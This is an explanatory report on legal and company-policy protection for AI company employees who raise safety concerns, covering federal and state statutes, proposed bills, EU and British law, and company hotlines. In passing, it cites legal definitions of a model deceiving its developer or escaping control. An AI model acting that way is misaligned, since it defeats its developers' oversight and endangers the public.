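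The important documents in Balesni's case are the authorisation he says he received and the version of the proposal he sent to Greenblatt, which someone who knows OpenAI's secrets could check for them. In Korbak's case, the important documents are his instructions for working with METR and the company's policy on messaging apps, along with the dates employees received them. METR and Greenblatt may also have copies of some exchanges, unless the messages have been permanently deleted.

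These records could show whether the three broke the rules, but OpenAI could still have used a real violation as a pretext. To rule that out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated the others it questioned about the leak, including whether any who had also used Signal with outsiders kept their jobs. Messages between the people who made the decision would also help. A plan to remove Korbak dating from the argument over METR's access, before The Information's story, would be strong evidence of retaliation. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the decision-makers first discussed dismissal after investigators had found a serious breach, and never brought up the researchers' criticism.

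OpenAI would not have to publish any of this, because the two sides could agree on an independent lawyer to read the files in confidence and report only whether the breach was real and whether others had done something similar without being punished. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns. The three could also waive their privacy, which the company gives as its reason for saying so little.

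## Does the law protect an AI company employee who speaks out?

Most employees in the United States work at will, so an employee who speaks out is protected only if a statute covers both what she reports and whom she tells. Most such statutes cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI staff is legal.

### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law to charge it under after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who privately told a government agency might therefore have had no legal recourse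 if the company fired her. Bullock and Arnold wrote this in mid-2025, before California passed its law on frontier AI.

The gap exists largely because Congress has passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and, later, the airlines. Some of these laws protect people who report dangers as well as those who report illegal conduct. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. No federal law gives AI company staff the same right.

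Protecting only reports of illegal conduct makes the law clearer. A court can compare what a company did with what a statute requires, and managers know in advance which complaints they mustn't punish, whereas how dangerous a model is remains a matter of judgement. But the limit suits a new technology badly, because someone who notices a danger before legislators do has no violation to report.

### Federal law in force

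**The Sarbanes-Oxley Act**, the corporate fraud law passed after Enron, gives some AI staff fairly strong protection. It covers employees of publicly traded companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors. It protects them when they report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the rules of the SEC, the financial markets regulator. They can report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to investigate.

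An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of her complaint. She can get back her job, her lost pay with interest and her legal costs. The company can't force the dispute into private arbitration, even if her contract requires it.

Google and Microsoft staff have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's gained it when the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI was still privately held that autumn, so its staff generally had to rely on other protections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that even at a listed company, the report has to involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A researcher may qualify if she thinks her company misled investors about a failed safety test,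 but not if the company has accurately described a plan that she thinks is reckless.

The Act's burden of proof helps employees a good deal. The employee has to show that her report was probably a *contributing factor* in her punishment, meaning it played some part. The company then loses unless it shows by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have punished her anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that she doesn't have to prove the company meant to retaliate.

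This could help the 16 dismissed employees in the earlier example. They would all lose under the usual standard, because there was a 63% chance that the company would have dismissed each of them anyway. Clear and convincing evidence has no official percentage, but lawyers often put it at about 75%. So an employee with some evidence that her concerns contributed to her dismissal, such as an angry email from her manager, would win unless the company had stronger evidence than the 63% figure.

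**SEC Rule 21F-17** forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements was based on this rule. Only the SEC can enforce it, so an employee can't use it to win her job back.

An employee who suffers retaliation may be able to sue under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers reinstatement and twice her lost pay. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. An employee who raises a problem with her manager first, as companies usually ask, and loses her job the next day has no claim under the act.

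**The Defend Trade Secrets Act** of 2016 lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, without liability under federal or state trade secret law, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in sealed court filings. Courts have generally treated this immunity as a defence that the employee has to establish, so she may have to go through part of a lawsuit before it helps her. The Act doesn't stop the company from firing her, and it doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

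**The National Labor Relations Act** protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, whether they speak to one another, to managers or to the press. It excludes supervisors, managers, contractors and, as the SpaceX engineers found, employees of companies covered by the Railway Labor Act, which governs railways and airlines. Employees can't sue under it themselves. Lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board bring the case, and they have to show that the joint activity was a motivating factor in the punishment. The employer can defend itself by showing that it would probably have done the same anyway. Employees who win usually get their jobs and lost pay back.

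Three engineers who complain together that the safety team works 90-hour weeks probably qualify for legal protection, but they may not if they complain that the model is dangerous to the public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. They were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it.

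### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of the gap. Senator Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be any of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety;
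- a security lapse that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with the authority to act. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security comes close to fitting the last category. If he is right that OpenAI dismissed him over it, he might have had a good case under this bill.

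The two-step burden of proof comes from Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay, and damages that include her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or require her to go to arbitration first.

Double back pay can fall far short of what an employee loses when an AI company fires her. Suppose that Ines, the tester at Halden, earns $300,000 a year, loses her job over a report and finds an equally well-paid one after six months. Double back pay would give her $300,000, but she would also have lost $2 million in unvested equity, which the bill doesn't mention. She could ask for the equity as damages, or return to Halden and resume earning it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want Congress to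 add equity to the bill explicitly.

Employees could also miss the deadline for filing a complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that is the limit for going to court. The employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and for this step the bill uses the procedure of the aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress makes this clearer, an employee who relied on the six-year period might lose her case by missing the earlier deadline.

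Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition. They argue that an employee would have to prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that the company could point to any cosmetic measure as its response. The problem is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company's conduct fits the definition. If she knows that a safeguard failed in testing, the company's announcement of the safeguard shouldn't defeat her claim. Her claim would be weaker if she reported a danger on the day she found it, before anyone had had time to respond.

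The bill has plenty of support but has made little progress. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. A House bill with the same name is also pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. Sayidali and colleagues write that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

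In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by *unanimous consent*, a shortcut that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then. Grassley or another member could then reintroduce it.

### California

California has the most important state law, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or begun to. The older section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code applies to employers generally. Set beside the federal bill, they look like this:

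| | SB 53 | Labor Code section 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any statute, rule or regulation | A breach of federal law involving AI; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse |
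| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague on risk work who can investigate | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, on top of what other laws offer | Job, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Job, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

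SB 53 protects very few people. Ines qualifies because her job is to look for risks of a *critical safety incident*. This is roughly a catastrophe, an injury caused by the theft or loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe much more likely. The engineer who maintains Halden's computers doesn't qualify, even if he reads the same test results, and neither does a contractor.

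The danger also has to come from a *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

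Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. SB 53's rule on danger probably wouldn't have protected her unless she had reason to expect something far worse than what happened. The rule also might not help the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, because the cyberattacks they imagine would do tens of millions of dollars in damage, well below the rule's $1 billion damage threshold.

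SB 53 does, however, prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. An older law, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a breach of any statute, so it probably protects more of the people who might report such a statement than SB 53's own whistleblower section does. For example, an accountant at Halden who reported one to the Attorney General would be protected under section 1102.5, even though SB 53's section doesn't cover her.

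Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised figures on the reports in 2027. These rules were not yet in force when xAI dismissed Devin Kim in September 2025.

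California limits agreements that silence employees. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, forbids separation agreements that stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, and requires employers to give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Employers also can't forbid staff to talk about their working conditions. But these laws don't clearly stop a company from paying a departing researcher to promise never to call its lawful safety plan reckless.

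### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to contain no protection against retaliation, but employees there have less need of one because Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

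Since 2025, Illinois has had a rule similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. The rule is part of Illinois's general Whistleblower Act and covers good-faith reports to a government agency or a superior about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee who wins her case can get her job and lost pay back. Whatever protection Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, adds for staff, an AI engineer in Chicago already has protection for reporting some dangers that break no law, unlike an engineer in San Francisco.

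Utah tried to go further than New York by writing protection into its AI law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), also known as HB 286, would have combined public safety plans with whistleblower protection for people working on frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and that it cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed". In the quoted part of the letter, the White House objects to the whole bill and doesn't single out the whistleblower clause.

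### Would the FRONTIER Act displace these laws?

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill on catastrophic AI risk. The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the two had published in June. They split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

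The draft contained whistleblower protections, but they don't seem to be in the part introduced as the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of that bill, lists audits, emergency powers and a confidential way to report serious incidents to the government, but no ban on retaliation. The summary may have left out a clause. If it is complete, an employee who sent the government a confidential report would have no new protection if her employer identified her.

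The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on retaliation belongs to none of these areas, so SB 53's whistleblower section might survive, but it would be much less useful. If Halden no longer had to follow California's transparency rules, an employee who reported that Halden had broken them would no longer be reporting a violation. SB 53 would still protect her for warning about catastrophic danger if she worked on risk. New York's section 740 and the Illinois act would probably be safe because they apply to employers in general.

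Trahan has since been revising the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a *Politico* report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Under that version, most conduct that violates SB 53 would still violate it.

### Europe

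The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority.

The Directive also lets them go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another justified reason for its actions. National laws set the compensation, and no contract can waive the employee's rights.

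The Directive, like most American statutes, covers breaches of law, but the AI Act makes much more conduct illegal. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore report a suspected violation. In California, ignoring the same risk often breaks no law, so an employee could report it only as a danger.

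In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reports from people who work with the companies that make them. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but European employment law generally wouldn't protect her from dismissal by an American employer.

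In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest, whether or not a law is being broken. She can tell her employer, a lawyer or an official on a prescribed list. Wider disclosure, including to the press, has to meet stricter conditions, such as that she isn't acting for personal gain and that going public is reasonable in the circumstances. Any agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

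Retaliation is harder to prove in Britain than in California. A British tribunal has to find that the disclosure was the main reason for a dismissal, whereas under the California laws it need only have contributed. An employee who wins in Britain can receive compensation with no upper limit. Britain has no single AI regulator, so it isn't always clear which official an employee should tell.

### Three employees at Halden

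Suppose Halden is a privately held company in California that has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year. It dismisses three people after they speak out.

Ines tells the Attorney General that the new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands. SB 53 protects her because her job is to assess this kind of risk, the danger is catastrophic, test results support her belief, and the Attorney General is on the list of recipients. If Halden has also told the public that the model passed the test, she is reporting a violation too, and section 1102.5 applies. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, Halden must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

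She would lose most of this protection if she sent the same results to METR instead, since outside evaluators aren't on the list. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would face the same problem if they sued over their contacts with outside safety organisations. Concerns they raised with managers might be protected, depending on what they said.

**Joel**, an engineer who keeps Halden's computers running, gives a journalist the same results. Neither California law protects him, because neither covers disclosures to the press. Sarbanes-Oxley and the proposed federal act don't cover them either. He also has no immunity for disclosing any trade secrets in the results, so Halden could both dismiss and sue him. If he had gone to the Attorney General instead, SB 53 still wouldn't have protected him, but section 1102.5 would have if he reasonably believed that Halden had broken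 the law.

An employee's legal protection when he speaks to a journalist may depend on what he says and where he works. If he and two colleagues complained about their working hours, US federal labour law would probably protect them. If he argued that California should tighten SB 53 and revealed no secrets, he might be able to rely on an old state law that forbids employers to control their employees' political activity. In Britain or the EU, a court would at least consider whether he had good reason to go to the press.

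Marta, a product manager at Halden, emails the board to say that the chief executive is dishonest and shouldn't run the company. The board is the right place to raise this, since it can investigate him and has authority over everyone at Halden. But dishonesty alone doesn't violate any statute. SB 53 doesn't cover her because she doesn't work on catastrophic risk. Federal labour law doesn't protect her either, because it excludes managers and she acted alone. If Halden dismisses her the next morning and gives her email as the reason, she probably has no whistleblower claim.

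Section 1102.5 protects her if she reasonably believes that the chief executive broke the law by deceiving investors or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Her case is much weaker if he misled only the directors. That may breach his duty to the company, but this duty comes largely from court decisions, and section 1102.5 requires a breach of a statute, rule or regulation.

| | Ines, safety tester | Joel, engineer | Marta, manager |
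|---|---|---|---|
| Told | The Attorney General | A journalist | The board |
| About | A catastrophic danger | The same danger | A dishonest chief executive |
| Protection now | Strong | Almost none | None, unless he broke a law |
| Under the proposed federal act | Strong, if she tells a regulator or Congress | None | Only if his conduct fits one of its categories |

Marta's complaint resembles those that some senior OpenAI staff took to their board about Sam Altman in 2023. The staff reportedly accused him of lying and of setting people against one another, neither of which is a crime. The proposed federal act would do little to protect an employee with such a complaint unless she could connect the leader's conduct to a specific danger, for example by showing that he had hidden a failed safety test from the directors.

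### The dispute over reform

Hardly anyone in this debate publicly defends firing an engineer who warns the government about a bioweapon. People disagree about which other speakers, subjects and audiences the law should cover.

Gitau and colleagues would extend legal protection to outside evaluators who get access to a company's systems under a written agreement. They may see the company hide bad test results, but they aren't its employees. The extension is sensible, though the remedies for employees may not suit evaluators. A court can order a company to take back an employee, but ordering it to keep giving secrets to an outside organisation it no longer trusts would be much more intrusive, so damages might work better.

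They also want to forbid employers from using an employee's immigration status to retaliate. Someone on an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign worker to an employer, usually has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Double back pay awarded two years later would come too late to help her stay.

The bill already bans waivers, but a waiver that no court would enforce can still frighten an employee who doesn't know that. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about lawsuits, which can deter an employee even if she would eventually win. Gitau and colleagues would therefore go further and adapt SEC Rule 21F-17 to forbid companies from discouraging protected reports at all, including through confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. This change seems one of the easiest to justify, because a company loses nothing legitimate by deleting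 a clause it couldn't enforce.

The main argument for caution concerns trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold support the bill, but they warn that a broader one might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors with impunity. They think the current text avoids this by protecting only reports to officials or inside the company. It also covers only "lawful" acts, so an employee who broke into a server for evidence might have no claim. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. A judge would then have to decide, long after the secret was out, whether the employee had been right to go public. European courts already make such decisions, but a Silicon Valley company could reasonably worry about what it would lose before the ruling.

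Critics also fear that an employee who expects to lose her job will make a complaint just to keep it. This happened in the Hamburg laboratory game when protection didn't depend on whether a report was true. The bill requires a reasonable belief, which should exclude invented complaints, though perhaps not exaggerated ones.

Another proposal from Gitau and colleagues would make the problem worse. They would have courts presume retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proved otherwise. This is reasonable for someone who rarely complains, but the presumption would permanently cover a safety tester who reports a danger every month, whatever the reason for her dismissal. For such jobs, it would be better to compare the employee's treatment with that of her colleagues.

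People disagree about penalties for similar reasons. The bill makes a company compensate the employee but doesn't fine it. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and prison for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, 5,000 times the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5. The smaller fine won't deter such a company, but the larger one might also make a manager hesitate to dismiss a bad engineer who had once filed a report.

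The last objection is that companies can't follow a different rule in every state. This is a serious objection to state rules on audits and incident reports, since two states may require different documents by different deadlines. It is much weaker against retaliation rules, because no state requires a company to punish anyone. Halden could comply in every state by following the broadest rule and not retaliating against its critics.

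Some whistleblower groups fear that Congress will offer a federal law on retaliation in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its allies backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but rejected any such trade, because without state laws, whistleblowers' concerns "would no longer be violations of a law". They also accused the companies that want state rules removed of consistently opposing federal ones. Six months earlier, Bullock and Arnold had noticed no substantial industry resistance to the whistleblower bill, so the accusation may fit AI regulation in general better than this bill.

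Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but Donald Trump can still veto bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will be one of the new members. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his plans.

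## Do company policies and reporting channels make it safe to speak?

An AI company can promise its staff protection that the law doesn't give them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for such promises in June 2024, in the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. Broad confidentiality agreements also stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

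Seven people signed by name, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The two former employees could no longer lose their jobs there, so they presumably feared something else, such as losing equity or a future employer's goodwill.

### Four promises

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to the following:

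1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff will have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
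4. The company won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The promise about confidential information is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it before going public. This gives the company a reason to build a good process, since it would then usually learn of a problem before the press did.

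According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. The hotline had opened that April, according to OpenAI's policy page, yet four people who could have used it still put their concerns in a public letter. They may not have trusted it. They were also asking for a way to raise concerns with independent experts, and the hotline sent reports to people inside OpenAI.

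### What the companies have published

In October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, OpenAI (2024) became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The original was three pages long. A 13-page revision by OpenAI (2026), dated 12 January, covers interns and contractors as well as employees. It prohibits retaliation and allows anyone to report to a government body without telling the company first.

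Anthropic took longer and has published less. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a framework for managing dangerous capabilities, committed the company to letting staff report breaches of the framework anonymously. Anthropic published the rules for these reports that December. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, points out in a first assessment, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), that the rules cover only breaches of the framework. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

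xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason. OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it lets recruits read it before they join.

The table measures the companies against the four promises. A dash means that the company doesn't appear to have published a commitment.

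| Company | No bans on criticism | Anonymous reporting | Open criticism | Confidential information made public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped one-sided exit bans, May 2024 | Hotline, April 2024; current policy, January 2026 | Promises to protect internal debate, January 2026 | Counts as misconduct, with limited exceptions in the EU |
| Anthropic | Began removing standard bans, June 2024 | Policy on breaches of its safety framework, December 2025 | Said its policy protects external reports, November 2025 | – |
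| Google DeepMind | – | No published policy, January 2026 | – | – |
| Meta | Enforced a ban against a former employee, March 2025 | No published policy, January 2026 | – | – |
| xAI | – | Private policy, July 2025 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Not among the companies AIWI assessed | – | – |

A company without a published policy may still have a decent reporting channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to take anonymous complaints about accounting from staff, so employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft have at least that channel, though it won't help someone who is worried about pathogens.

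OpenAI comes closest to what the letter calls for on anonymous reporting and falls furthest short on confidential information. Its document on raising concerns lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct and, outside the EU, makes no exception for employees who have tried every other route.

The policy also lists the use of unapproved communication channels. So when OpenAI objected to its researchers' use of Signal in autumn 2026, it could point to a written rule that was at least nine months old. But the policy doesn't specify which apps OpenAI had approved.

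### What makes a channel credible

Employees first need to know who will read their reports. AIWI criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for giving the legal team control, since a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, even from the employee who reports a concern. The 2026 version puts the compliance team in charge. AIWI welcomed this change in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) but couldn't tell how independent the team is of the lawyers, the personnel department or the executives.

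At Anthropic, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was the co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about him went to the company's president. An executive who knows the safety work can quickly understand a technical complaint and act on it, which a compliance officer might not be able to do. But the executive may also have helped make the decision that the complaint is about.

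Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. OpenAI promises that it can't see technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the content of a report can reveal who wrote it. Suppose Ines and four colleagues at Halden are the only people who have seen the failed pathogen test. An anonymous report about it must come from one of the five. If Ines has already objected in the staff channel, her manager might think she is three times as likely as each of the others to have written it, which is a 43% chance.

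Reporting anonymously can weaken an employee's later retaliation case. If her manager correctly guesses that she made the report but says nothing, she has very little evidence that he knew.

Deadlines matter because a warning about a release is of little use after the release. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns, and promises only that the compliance team will tell the employee when it has finished its review. Ines's model is due out next week, so under these rules Halden could follow the procedure and still release the model before anyone had read her test results.

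When an OpenAI employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They don't have to decide whether the employee is right. This limit is sensible, because a compliance team shouldn't overrule the company's scientists on how dangerous a model is. But if an employee thinks the right people have made a reckless decision, the review may not address that concern.

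AIWI found no way to appeal in OpenAI's policy, and no commitment to measure how well the system works or to report on its use to the board, staff or public. Anthropic has promised to monitor its own channel and have both insiders and outsiders review it, but this doesn't oblige it to publish the results.

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. The share of anonymous reports is probably more informative than the total. If a company receives 40 reports a year and the number of anonymous ones falls from 30 to 10, its staff have probably become less afraid.

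Even a generous policy may not be binding. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates rights that a court will enforce only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't cancel them, as at-will contracts typically do. If OpenAI retaliated against an employee for a report that no statute covered, the employee might have no claim, even though the company has promised not to retaliate.

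### A complaint about the chief executive

Suppose Halden has adopted OpenAI's policy word for word. Marta, the product manager, wants to report that the chief executive told the directors a model had passed a safety test that it had failed. Her complaint would go through these steps:

1. Marta writes to the hotline without giving her name. The compliance team, which runs it, aims to acknowledge her report within two business days.
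2. The team decides what kind of complaint it is. Deceiving the board about a test is misconduct if it broke a law or a company policy, and it may also be a safety concern. If Marta had written only that he lies and sets executives against one another, the team could treat this as a "purely interpersonal" issue, which the policy generally excludes.
3. If the team treats it as misconduct, it checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. It may notify the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious enough, but it doesn't have to.
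4. The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with the personnel department and others who need to know, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager".
6. The team tells Marta when it has closed the case.

The procedure would work reasonably well for a complaint about a team leader. But if the complaint is about the chief executive, every investigator works for the company he runs. His "appropriate manager" ought to be the board, but the policy doesn't specify this. AIWI noticed the same gap, which matters more now that California's SB 53 requires companies to withhold reports from the officers accused in them.

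The safety route might suit Marta better. The compliance team would have to ask whether the decision-makers had enough information, and directors who had been told a false test result plainly didn't have enough. The team could then take the matter to the board's safety committee, but it could also take it to "senior leadership", which might mean the man she is accusing.

Marta could skip all of this and write to a director, as some senior OpenAI staff did in 2023. The policy doesn't forbid it, but directors aren't on its list of people to tell.

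She could also report outside the company. OpenAI's policy mentions that staff can use the California Attorney General's hotline to report "violations of fiduciary responsibility", and a chief executive who deceives his board may well have committed one. Halden would therefore have promised not to punish her for a report that section 1102.5 might not protect, though it is unclear whether she could enforce that promise.

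### Outside ratings, and what staff think

AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy revision had significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. The reviewers described this as a preliminary assessment of a document and had no evidence about how OpenAI handles real reports. They had also discussed their criticisms with OpenAI's leadership beforehand, though OpenAI told them it was already rewriting the policy.

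AI companies have made modest progress since mid-2025 in publishing their whistleblowing policies. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign that July for companies to publish them, only OpenAI had done so. By January 2026, Anthropic had published part of its policy, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index rates how open companies are about their policies separately from how good the policies are. Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies can decline to answer. For the November 2025 edition, Anthropic provided unpublished details of its whistleblowing policy, including who it covered and how it protected confidentiality (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Chinese developer Z.ai chose not to answer the whistleblowing questions (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An index like this can show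 which companies have thought about the problem, but a company that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it could still score well.

Staff would know better whether it is safe to speak, but there is little usable survey evidence from them. On its campaign page, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. "Many" could mean a fifth of them or nearly all, and people who answer questions from a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The claim is plausible, especially about not knowing the policy, since few people read one before they need it. But we can't use it to estimate how many staff would be afraid to use the hotline.

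The National Whistleblower Center generally advises employees to avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles reports. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, is the lawyer behind the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts. In support of this advice, AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally.

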